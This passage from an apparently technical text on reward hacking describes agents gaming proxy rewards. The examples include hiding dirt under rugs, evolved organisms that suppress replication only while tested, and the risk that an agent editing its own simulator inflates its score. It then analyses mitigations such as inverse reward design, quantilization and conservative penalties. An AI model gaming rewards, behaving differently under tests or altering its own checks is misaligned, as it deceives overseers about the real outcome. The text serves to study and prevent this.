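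An agent can game the sensor in two ways. It can hide dirt under a rug, or it can vacuum dirt up and never deliver it. The study's cost signal adds 1 for each rug placed over dirt, and 1 if the agent is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Every patch that the sensor no longer detects is in the bin, under a rug or in the vacuum, so over an episode

improvement in proxy reward = true reward + cost

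This is the identity R_sim = R_true + M, with the cost signal as M.

The repair subtracts the cost from the training reward after multiplying it by 2.0, a number that stays fixed throughout training. Covering a patch used to earn 1 point and now loses 1 overall, apart from a small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin. Each agent's final policy gave these results:

| | Trained on the proxy | Trained with the charge |
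|---|---|---|
| Squares that read as clean (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |

The added cost stopped the agent from using rugs, and the true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. The study also claims that the repaired agent no longer abandons dirt, but its own figures list a cost of 1 for an episode without rugs, so the agent must have been carrying one patch of dirt at the end.

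Discounting may have contributed to the unfinished cleaning, which the study attributes to inefficient movement near the walls. The agent earns its point when it picks up the dirt, but the penalty for not delivering it comes only at the last step. With the study's discount factor of 0.95 per step, a penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away counts for 0.98, slightly less than the point already earned.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the charge. The repaired agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote those demonstrations during training, and the agent's true reward fell back towards the unrepaired agent's. The charge made honest cleaning the better choice, but it probably wasn't enough by itself, because the agent still needed help to discover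 how to clean honestly.

A hard limit that ended an episode after K units of cost would give a firmer guarantee than a fixed multiplier, because the true reward could never fall more than K below the improvement in the proxy. The study includes a proof of this but no experiment with an agent trained that way.

Both remedies require the designer to know beforehand how the agent can exploit the simulator. The cost signal covers rugs and undelivered dirt because the designer built both into the world. If the agent could also push dirt behind the sensor, the signal would not record it and the identity would fail. A company that has never considered milling has the same problem with its brackets.

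### Corrections from real tests

Building a design and watching it fail can expose faults that nobody had listed. Nehme and colleagues built robots and tested them on ten obstacles, such as a wall, a rope and a seesaw, each at three levels of difficulty. Their first simulator used public data about the parts. None of the 15 robots that passed in it crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh.

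A language-model agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then corrected the simulator. It first asked people to take simple measurements. One showed that a friction pin holds a torque of about 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent also compared videos of real runs with their simulations and added missing effects, including joints that come loose under load and batteries whose voltage sags. It kept a change only if the simulator then reproduced the videos used for fitting and still matched a separate set.

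Four agents designed new robots in the corrected simulator, and the researchers built every design that passed. When a robot failed on the real course at one of the two easier levels, the agent that designed it received the video. The agent could make a small change to its own copy of the simulator, but only if the change made the failed robot fail in simulation too. It then submitted a redesign, which had to pass in simulation even when motor strength and other uncertain values varied.

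In one case, a robot's spoked wheels spun against a ridge that they had climbed in simulation. The agent lowered the simulator's coefficient of friction between hard plastic and the ridge from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. The redesigned robot, which moved on rotating legs, crossed the real ridges.

| Robots that had passed in simulation | Crossed the real course |
|---|---|
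| First designs, public part data | 0 of 15 |
| New designs, corrected simulator, all levels | 57 of 86 (66%) |
| The same, two easier levels only | 49 of 67 (73%) |
| Two easier levels, after one round of redesign | 62 of 67 (93%) |

At the hardest level, only 8 of 19 crossed. The rise from 73% to 93% measures how well the agent recovered on the same obstacle after just watching a failure, so it doesn't predict how the next new design will do. Nehme and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the redesigns and didn't measure how much the simulator corrections contributed. The agents were language models, which wrote designs and programs, rather than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

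Most of the faults the researchers corrected were errors in the simulated physics. A real test exposes a missing cost only if someone measures that cost. The videos showed slipping tyres but not the 80 minutes somebody had spent assembling the robot. Neither the corrections nor the redesigns gave the agents a reason to use fewer pieces. The researchers spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots. For a pressure vessel or a chemical plant, a single real test could cost more than the mistake it prevents.

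### Exploits as bug reports

Lehman and colleagues view exploits positively, calling them "unintended debugging". When a search exploits a fault, it reveals the fault to researchers, who can then fix it before it does damage elsewhere. Several of their cases support this. In one, Karl Sims's simulated swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts, because the simulator handled fast motion inaccurately. After Sims fixed this and other faults, the search found many realistic ways to move.

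Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He first tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones, but the organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever the test's inputs appeared. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so many passed the test. He succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line.

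*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) uses language-model agents to search for exploits deliberately. One agent writes a robot simulation, and another tries to break it using only actions that a robot could legally take. The first agent then repairs the faults. They complete three rounds of this before anyone trains a robot in the simulation. The process finds faults such as objects that fly away or pass through walls. It is less suited to finding missing costs, because a simulation can model an action's physics correctly and still omit its cost. Separate agents check the reward for each task, but they too need a definition of what it should include.

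An agent may repair the simulator without being told to. *Autonomous agentic design for photonics* (2026) describes an agent that designs optical components. The agent corrected three simulator faults that its developers hadn't anticipated. In one, the simulated region was too small for some of the shapes, and the agent noticed that its results didn't match the physics it expected. But an agent that can edit its simulator could also edit it to raise its own score. The rule in *RoboBuilder* is useful for this reason, because it required a change to reproduce a failure that had been filmed.

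The main evidence against the optimistic view is William Punch's carbon project, in which physicists hoped to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search first put every atom at the same point. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the physicists' model hadn't caught it. After the physicists patched that gap, the search broke a second physical law. The search had correctly identified two flaws in the model, but the physicists left without a new structure.

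Two failed rounds don't prove that a third would have failed, and Ofria succeeded by persisting. But the search exposes only the fault that currently earns the most reward, so a model with ten exploitable gaps may need ten repairs before it yields a usable design. That is easier to justify when each round means rerunning a simulation overnight than when it means rebuilding a plant.

Punch's physicists knew at once that each result was wrong, because atoms can't share a point. A bracket that takes too long to mill is harder to catch because it is physically possible, and the company may make thousands before anyone compares the workshop's bills with the forecast. Debugging by exploit is too slow for faults like that, so designers need ways to limit the loss from costs they haven't yet identified.

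## Optimizing when some costs remain unknown

A factory's engineers can't penalize wall failures they have never considered, but they can limit how far an agent exploits whatever the score leaves out. Four methods attempt this without identifying the missing cost. They use other information, such as the setting the designers had in mind, a record of past designs, or an estimate of where a model is unreliable.

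We can compare them using the steel vessel. Suppose the factory currently uses walls of 1.5 to 5 centimetres, with every thickness in that range equally common. These vessels cost 463 euros on average, 325 for steel and 138 for failures. The best vessel costs 400 euros, and an ordinary search of the incomplete simulator returns one that costs 4,010.

### Reading the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it leads to good behaviour there. The reward is therefore good evidence about what they want in those situations, but weak evidence about anything they didn't consider.

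In one example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target across dirt and grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might encounter lava, so her reward has no penalty for it. An ordinary agent treats the missing penalty as zero and drives through the lava.

Their model describes a route ξ by its features φ(ξ), such as the number of squares of each terrain. The reward is w·φ(ξ), where w gives each feature a weight. Alice writes the weights w̃, while the true weights are w*. The model assumes that she tends to write weights that make the robot do well on the map she has in mind:

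$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \text{map}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde{w}, \text{map})\right]\right)$$

Here π is the behaviour that Alice's weights produce, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior, the probability of each possible set of true weights given what she wrote:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \text{map}) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}\right)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

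The vector φ̃ holds the average features of the robot's behaviour on Alice's map, P(w) is the probability of the weights before seeing her reward, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

In an invented example, a robot can take six squares of dirt or a four-square shortcut with three squares of grass, and it loses 1 point per step. Alice can write a reward that subtracts 2 points per grass square, which sends the robot along the dirt, or one that ignores grass, which sends it along the shortcut. She writes the first. If the true penalty is 2 points per grass square, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −10, so with β = 1 she would choose this reward 98% of the time. If grass has no penalty, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and she would choose it only 12% of the time. Starting from even odds, the robot should now be 89% confident that grass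 has the penalty.

Neither route crosses lava, so Alice's choice is equally likely whatever weight lava has. The factor for lava cancels from the posterior, and the robot's beliefs about that weight don't change. The robot treats the weight as unknown, whereas an ordinary agent would set it to zero.

### Planning for the worst price

The uncertainty changes nothing unless the planner uses it. Suppose the robot now has to choose between a straight route of four squares, two of them lava, and a detour of eight dirt squares. It considers three effects of lava equally likely:

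| Points per lava square | Straight route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |

A robot that maximizes the average goes straight through, just like one that takes Alice's reward literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a planner that draws several sets of weights from the posterior and picks the route whose worst score is highest. The straight route could score −24, so this planner takes the detour.

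Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which option the planner chooses. If the programmers shift the features so that they are all zero for one option, that option scores zero under every set of weights. The planner will then choose it unless another option scores above zero under all of them. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring features relative to the robot's average behaviour on the training map.

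The main experiment used randomly generated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had 5% lava. In the simpler version, the robot had a lava sensor that the designer's reward didn't use. In the harder version, it had only 50 numerical readings per square, whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer's reward came from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. In both versions, the robot that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than the one that took the written reward literally.

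The results were worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of these labels, sometimes "target", so information about the unfamiliar terrain was lost before the inference began.

### When the forgotten cost was already there

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the setting its designer wrote it for. If the designer forgot a cost in that setting, the method can make the agent more confident in the mistake.

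The drone bracket illustrates this. Suppose the company considered both the plain and the pocketed bracket, and could have written a reward with or without milling. The version without milling selects the pocketed bracket. If milling costs 4 euros for the pocketed bracket and 1 euro for the plain one, as assumed earlier, their true rewards are −10 and −8. Under the model, the company then has only a 12% chance of writing this version. If milling is free, the chance is 73%. Starting from even odds, the agent therefore assigns an 86% probability to milling being free.

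The method works better if the company tells the agent that it had considered only old drawings without pockets. Deep pockets then have the same role as lava, and a worst-case planner avoids them. The engineers therefore don't have to name the missing cost, but they must accurately describe which designs they had considered.

The agent also needs a set of possible rewards that contains something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used linear rewards, and they note that a poor choice of features can exclude the true reward from the set. Their planner also avoids good surprises, such as an unfamiliar square that holds a pot of gold. Applying it to a slow engineering simulator would take a lot of computation, because the inference has to solve planning problems.

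### Sampling from the best tenth

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which an agent starts from a reference distribution, such as the designs that human engineers would produce. The agent ranks these designs by simulated reward and picks at random from the best fraction q. With 1,000 past designs and q = 0.1, it picks one of the 100 that score highest. This method doesn't require a theory of how designers make mistakes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, which Taylor presented at a 2016 workshop.

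The rule limits the expected missing cost. Let π_ref(d) be the probability of design d under the reference distribution and π_q(d) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only the best fraction q multiplies the probability of each surviving design by at most 1/q, so π_q(d) ≤ π_ref(d)/q. If M(d) is never negative, then

$$\sum_d \pi_q(d)\,M(d) \;\le\; \sum_d \frac{\pi_{ref}(d)}{q}\,M(d) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{ref}\left[M(d)\right]$$

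Suppose one of the 1,000 past designs has a missing cost of 10,000 euros, the others have none, and the faulty design has the highest simulated score. Picking at random costs 10 euros on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the faulty design once in 100 times, for an expected cost of 100 euros. With q = 0.01 the expected cost is 1,000 euros, and an agent that always picks the highest-scoring design pays 10,000. Both quantilizers have an expected cost exactly equal to the bound.

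No other rule with the same guarantee does better than a quantilizer. If a rule made some design more than 1/q times as probable as the reference distribution does, a missing cost that fell only on that design would break the bound. An agent therefore does best by putting the maximum allowed probability on the highest-scoring designs, as a quantilizer does.

A similar limit applies to the common shortcut of drawing n designs from the reference distribution and keeping the highest-scoring one. This makes any design at most n times as probable, so the expected missing cost rises at most n-fold. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyses this "best-of-n" rule for choosing among a language model's answers. If the errors in the score are normally distributed, the score's average overestimate for the chosen answer grows without limit as n increases. The paper also studies a variant in which noise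 limits how closely the choice follows the score. If the score errors have standard deviation σ_r and the noise setting is σ, the variant's average overestimate levels off at σ_r²/σ.

With the noise, and with σ_r and σ both equal to 1, the overestimate can't exceed 1, but the chosen answer outscores an ordinary one only 76% of the time. Without noise, the best of 1,000 answers outscores an ordinary one 99.9% of the time, but the average overestimate is 3.24, as it was for the 1,000 equally good brackets.

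### How good the reference distribution must be

A bound of ten times the reference cost is useful only if the reference cost is small. *When to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect a small cost when the reference consists of human demonstrations. A teacher may forget to penalize some failures, but probably not the ones they often commit themselves. For example, if a factory's vessels regularly burst, its operators would soon think to add a penalty for bursting.

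For the vessel, the choice of reference decides whether quantilization helps at all. The table shows average true costs for q = 0.1:

| Reference distribution | Random choice (€) | Quantilizer (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice, 1.5 to 5 cm | 463 | 407 |
| All thicknesses, 0.1 to 10 cm | 691 | 1,025 |

In the first row, the quantilizer uses walls of 1.5 to 1.85 centimetres and does almost as well as the best vessel. Expected failure costs rise from 138 to 240 euros, well below the bound of about 1,380. In the second row, the best-scoring tenth has walls up to about 1.1 centimetres thick, so the quantilizer does worse than picking at random.

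Past practice can also have large hidden costs that are offset by large hidden benefits. Selecting actions by their simulated score might then keep the costs and lose the benefits. MIRI's list of cases where quantilizers do poorly includes reference distributions in which ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

The bound can also fail when an agent makes repeated decisions. Suppose the factory installs two vessels side by side, and a costly accident happens only if both have walls among the thinnest tenth. Under the reference distribution, the chance of this is 1%. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately with q = 0.1, the accident becomes certain, so the expected cost rises 100-fold instead of tenfold. The bound still holds when the total cost is the sum of the vessels' separate costs. It also holds if the agent quantilizes over pairs of vessels, but each vessel's simulated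 score then improves less.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Quantilization caps how much more probable a design can become. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues instead subtract a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from a reference policy. Like their definition of hacking, the method relies on a positive correlation, ρ, between the simulated and true rewards across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In ordinary traffic, for instance, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher.

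Their main theorem says how much a policy must improve. Let Δ_sim and Δ_true be its gains over the reference policy in the two rewards per step, and let σ_sim and σ_true be the standard deviations of those rewards under the reference policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{true}}{\sigma_{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{sim}}{\sigma_{sim}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity χ² measures how unusual the new policy's behaviour is compared with the reference policy's. It is the ratio of how often the new policy visits a state and action to how often the reference policy does, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

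The bound follows from splitting the simulated reward into two parts. When both rewards are measured in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, the simulated reward equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder. Under that policy, the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, another policy can raise the average remainder by at most √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the simulated gain and dividing by ρ gives the guaranteed true gain.

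The agent makes the guarantee as strong as possible by maximizing its simulated reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_sim√(1 − ρ²). For the vessel, ρ is 0.96 with current practice as the reference. The best policy under this objective uses walls 1.5 to 2.5 centimetres thick, averaging 1.83. Simulated cost falls from 325 to 183 euros. The theorem guarantees a true saving of at least 52 euros, and the actual saving is 58, which lowers the average cost of a vessel to 405 euros.

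The factory couldn't do this calculation, because finding ρ requires the true reward. The theorem also excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does. Suppose the company's current brackets have no pockets and all take the same time to mill. The missing cost then doesn't vary under current practice, so ρ is exactly 1 and the formula gives a penalty of zero. Optimizing without a penalty is safe among brackets without pockets, but the theorem doesn't cover brackets that have them.

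### Comparing what the policy reaches

Many existing methods compare the actions that two policies choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the states and actions that the policies reach, because small changes in action can add up. In their glucose task, the simulated reward favours saving insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision chooses doses that look almost normal, but over 288 decisions a day the reductions add up and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, limits on actions alone can't guarantee an improvement. In a one-step problem such as the bracket, the two comparisons are the same.

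A computer can't calculate the difference in visits directly for a large problem, so the researchers train a second neural network to tell the two policies' visits apart. Its output estimates how unusual each visit is. The algorithm then subtracts a penalty for unusual visits from the agent's reward.

The table shows median true rewards over five training runs when the penalty is based on χ². Values closer to zero are better.

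| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, all three policies did far worse than the reference. Penalizing unusual visits prevented this, and in the traffic and glucose tasks it also recovered about 85% of the possible improvement. In the pandemic task, where the reward omits political cost, it recovered only 11%, and the best variant tested recovered 21%. The policy trained on the true reward probably behaves very differently from the governments that the reference policy imitates, so a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also keeps the agent away from the best policies.

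These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the best result for each method. Engineers who don't know the true reward couldn't pick the best strength this way. The χ² penalty did tend to work over a wider range of strengths than the more common KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the new policy's visits and the reference policy's. If the new policy visits something 100 times as often as the reference, the value that enters the average is 99 for χ² and only about 4.6 for the KL divergence.

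In 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the idea by training the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable reward that still has the assumed correlation with the simulated one. This replaces the fixed penalty. Their guarantee holds only if the true reward is among those considered, so engineers still have to assume a correlation they can't measure.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

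Pessimistic methods lower the score wherever a learned model might be wrong. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, apply this to agents that learn only from recorded data and can't run new trials. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state and reward from the records. Each also predicts how uncertain it is, and the largest of these uncertainties, u(s, a), becomes a penalty on the state and action:

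$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Other versions of the method measure how much the networks disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this disagreement estimates the model's uncertainty due to limited data, rather than randomness in the world.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is at least as large as the model's error everywhere and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score never exceeds its true return. An agent that maximizes the penalized score can still go beyond the recorded data when the expected gain justifies the risk. In practice, u comes from the networks' own estimates, which are not guaranteed to be at least as large as the error.

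On 12 sets of records from simulated running and hopping robots, the method scored higher than the same algorithm without a penalty on 11 and beat every alternative on 6. In another test, the agent learned from records of a simulated half-cheetah running but was rewarded for jumping as well. It scored 4,017 with the penalty and 2,971 without it. The best recorded run scored only 1,809, so the penalty didn't confine the agent to the behavior it had seen.

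However, the penalty can prevent an agent from matching good behaviour already in the records. In one of the 12 tests, half the records came from a fully trained hopper. Plain imitation scored 111.9, on a scale where an expert gets about 100, while the penalized agent scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that the method often fails to recover expert performance present in its data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the penalty for real robots, but engineers still have to choose its strength.

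Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, bring the same caution to one-step design. Their data are past designs x with measured scores y, and a network f learns to predict the score. An ordinary search would find designs that the network overrates, so they build that search into the training:

1. Start from past designs and take 50 small steps towards higher predicted scores.
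2. Lower the network's predictions for the designs found this way, and raise them for the recorded designs.
3. Keep fitting the recorded scores, and repeat.

In symbols, the network minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{data}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] + \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{found}\left[f(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{data}\left[f(x)\right]\right)$$

where α sets the degree of caution. If α is too small, the network still overrates unfamiliar designs. If it is too large, the final search can't move away from the data at all. Under certain assumptions, the trained network doesn't overestimate designs near the data. The method gave the best results on four of seven tasks, which included designing proteins and superconducting materials, and did 1.16 times as well as the best earlier method overall.

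### A cost that every model omits

None of this helps with a cost that is missing from all the data. Suppose several models learn to predict the simulated reward, and model i makes an error e_i(d). Its prediction is

$$f_i(d) = R_{true}(d) + M(d) + e_i(d)$$

The missing cost M(d) cancels out of the difference between two models' predictions, leaving e_i(d) − e_j(d). A penalty on disagreement is therefore the same whether M(d) is zero or a million euros.

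Suppose five models predict the simulated cost of the thinnest vessel as 9, 10, 10, 10 and 11 euros. These predictions are close because the models have all learned the price of steel correctly. Their standard deviation is about 0.63 euros, so even a λ of 10 adds a penalty of only about 6 euros. In the simulator, the thinnest vessel costs 190 euros less than the one with a 2-centimetre wall. If the models agree perfectly about the thicker wall, λ would have to exceed 300 to change the choice, and a penalty that strong would also rule out good designs over trivial disagreements.

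Yu and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap. Their proof compares two worlds that differ in how states follow one another but share a reward function. If that function omits a cost, the penalized score is still a lower limit on the simulated reward the policy would earn in the real world. Engineers would have to subtract M, which they don't know, to get a lower limit on the true reward. Yu and colleagues list the difficulty of writing a good reward as a separate risk of their approach.

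Pessimism suits errors in the simulated world, such as those in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned game. It can also reduce a missing cost by accident. If the factory's models were trained only on walls 1.5 to 5 centimetres thick, their predictions may differ for thinner walls, and the penalty for disagreement would then keep the agent away from them. But training the models on a few hundred simulator runs with thin walls would remove the disagreement. The agent would lose this protection even though the new runs contained no information about failures.

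Real records are more useful, provided they include the missing cost. If the measured score y for each past bracket came from the workshop's full bill, a conservative model's predictions would reflect the cost of milling even though nobody had listed it separately. With y taken from the simulator, the predictions would account only for weight and stress, however conservative they were.

### What caution costs the factory

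A method that avoids unfamiliar designs also rejects unfamiliar designs that would have been fine. The table shows the results of applying each method to the vessel, and its last column shows what the chosen vessels would cost if thin walls never failed.

| Method | Walls chosen (cm) | True cost (€) | Cost if failures were free (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 1.5 to 5 | 463 | 325 |
| Ordinary search | 0.1 | 4,010 | 10 |
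| Inverse reward design, worst case | 1.5 | 417 | 150 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.5 to 1.85 | 407 | 168 |
| χ² penalty | 1.5 to 2.5 | 405 | 183 |
| Penalty on disagreement | 0.1 | 4,010 | 10 |

The third row assumes that the agent knows its designers considered only walls of 1.5 to 5 centimetres and that it treats thinner ones like lava. The last row assumes that the agent's models have learned from simulations of every thickness.

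Each of the three helpful methods yields a vessel within 17 euros of the best one. If thin walls were harmless, these methods would cost the factory 140 to 173 euros more per vessel than an ordinary search. The penalty on disagreement adds no cost here because it doesn't change the choice of vessel.

The good results also depend on the factory already using some walls close to the best thickness. If it had only ever used walls of 3 to 5 centimetres, none of the three methods would go below 3, and the vessels would cost at least 433 euros. Making q smaller or the χ² penalty weaker wouldn't help, because neither method can choose a design that has zero probability under the reference. This makes the methods less useful to engineers who want reinforcement learning to find unfamiliar designs.

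An agent can lose less by asking a person than by avoiding everything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that an important use of their posterior will be asking the designer follow-up questions. The agent could recommend the 1.5-centimetre wall and report that a much thinner one would save another 140 euros if nothing else about it mattered. An engineer could reply that thin vessels burst, and the factory could then add a charge for failures.
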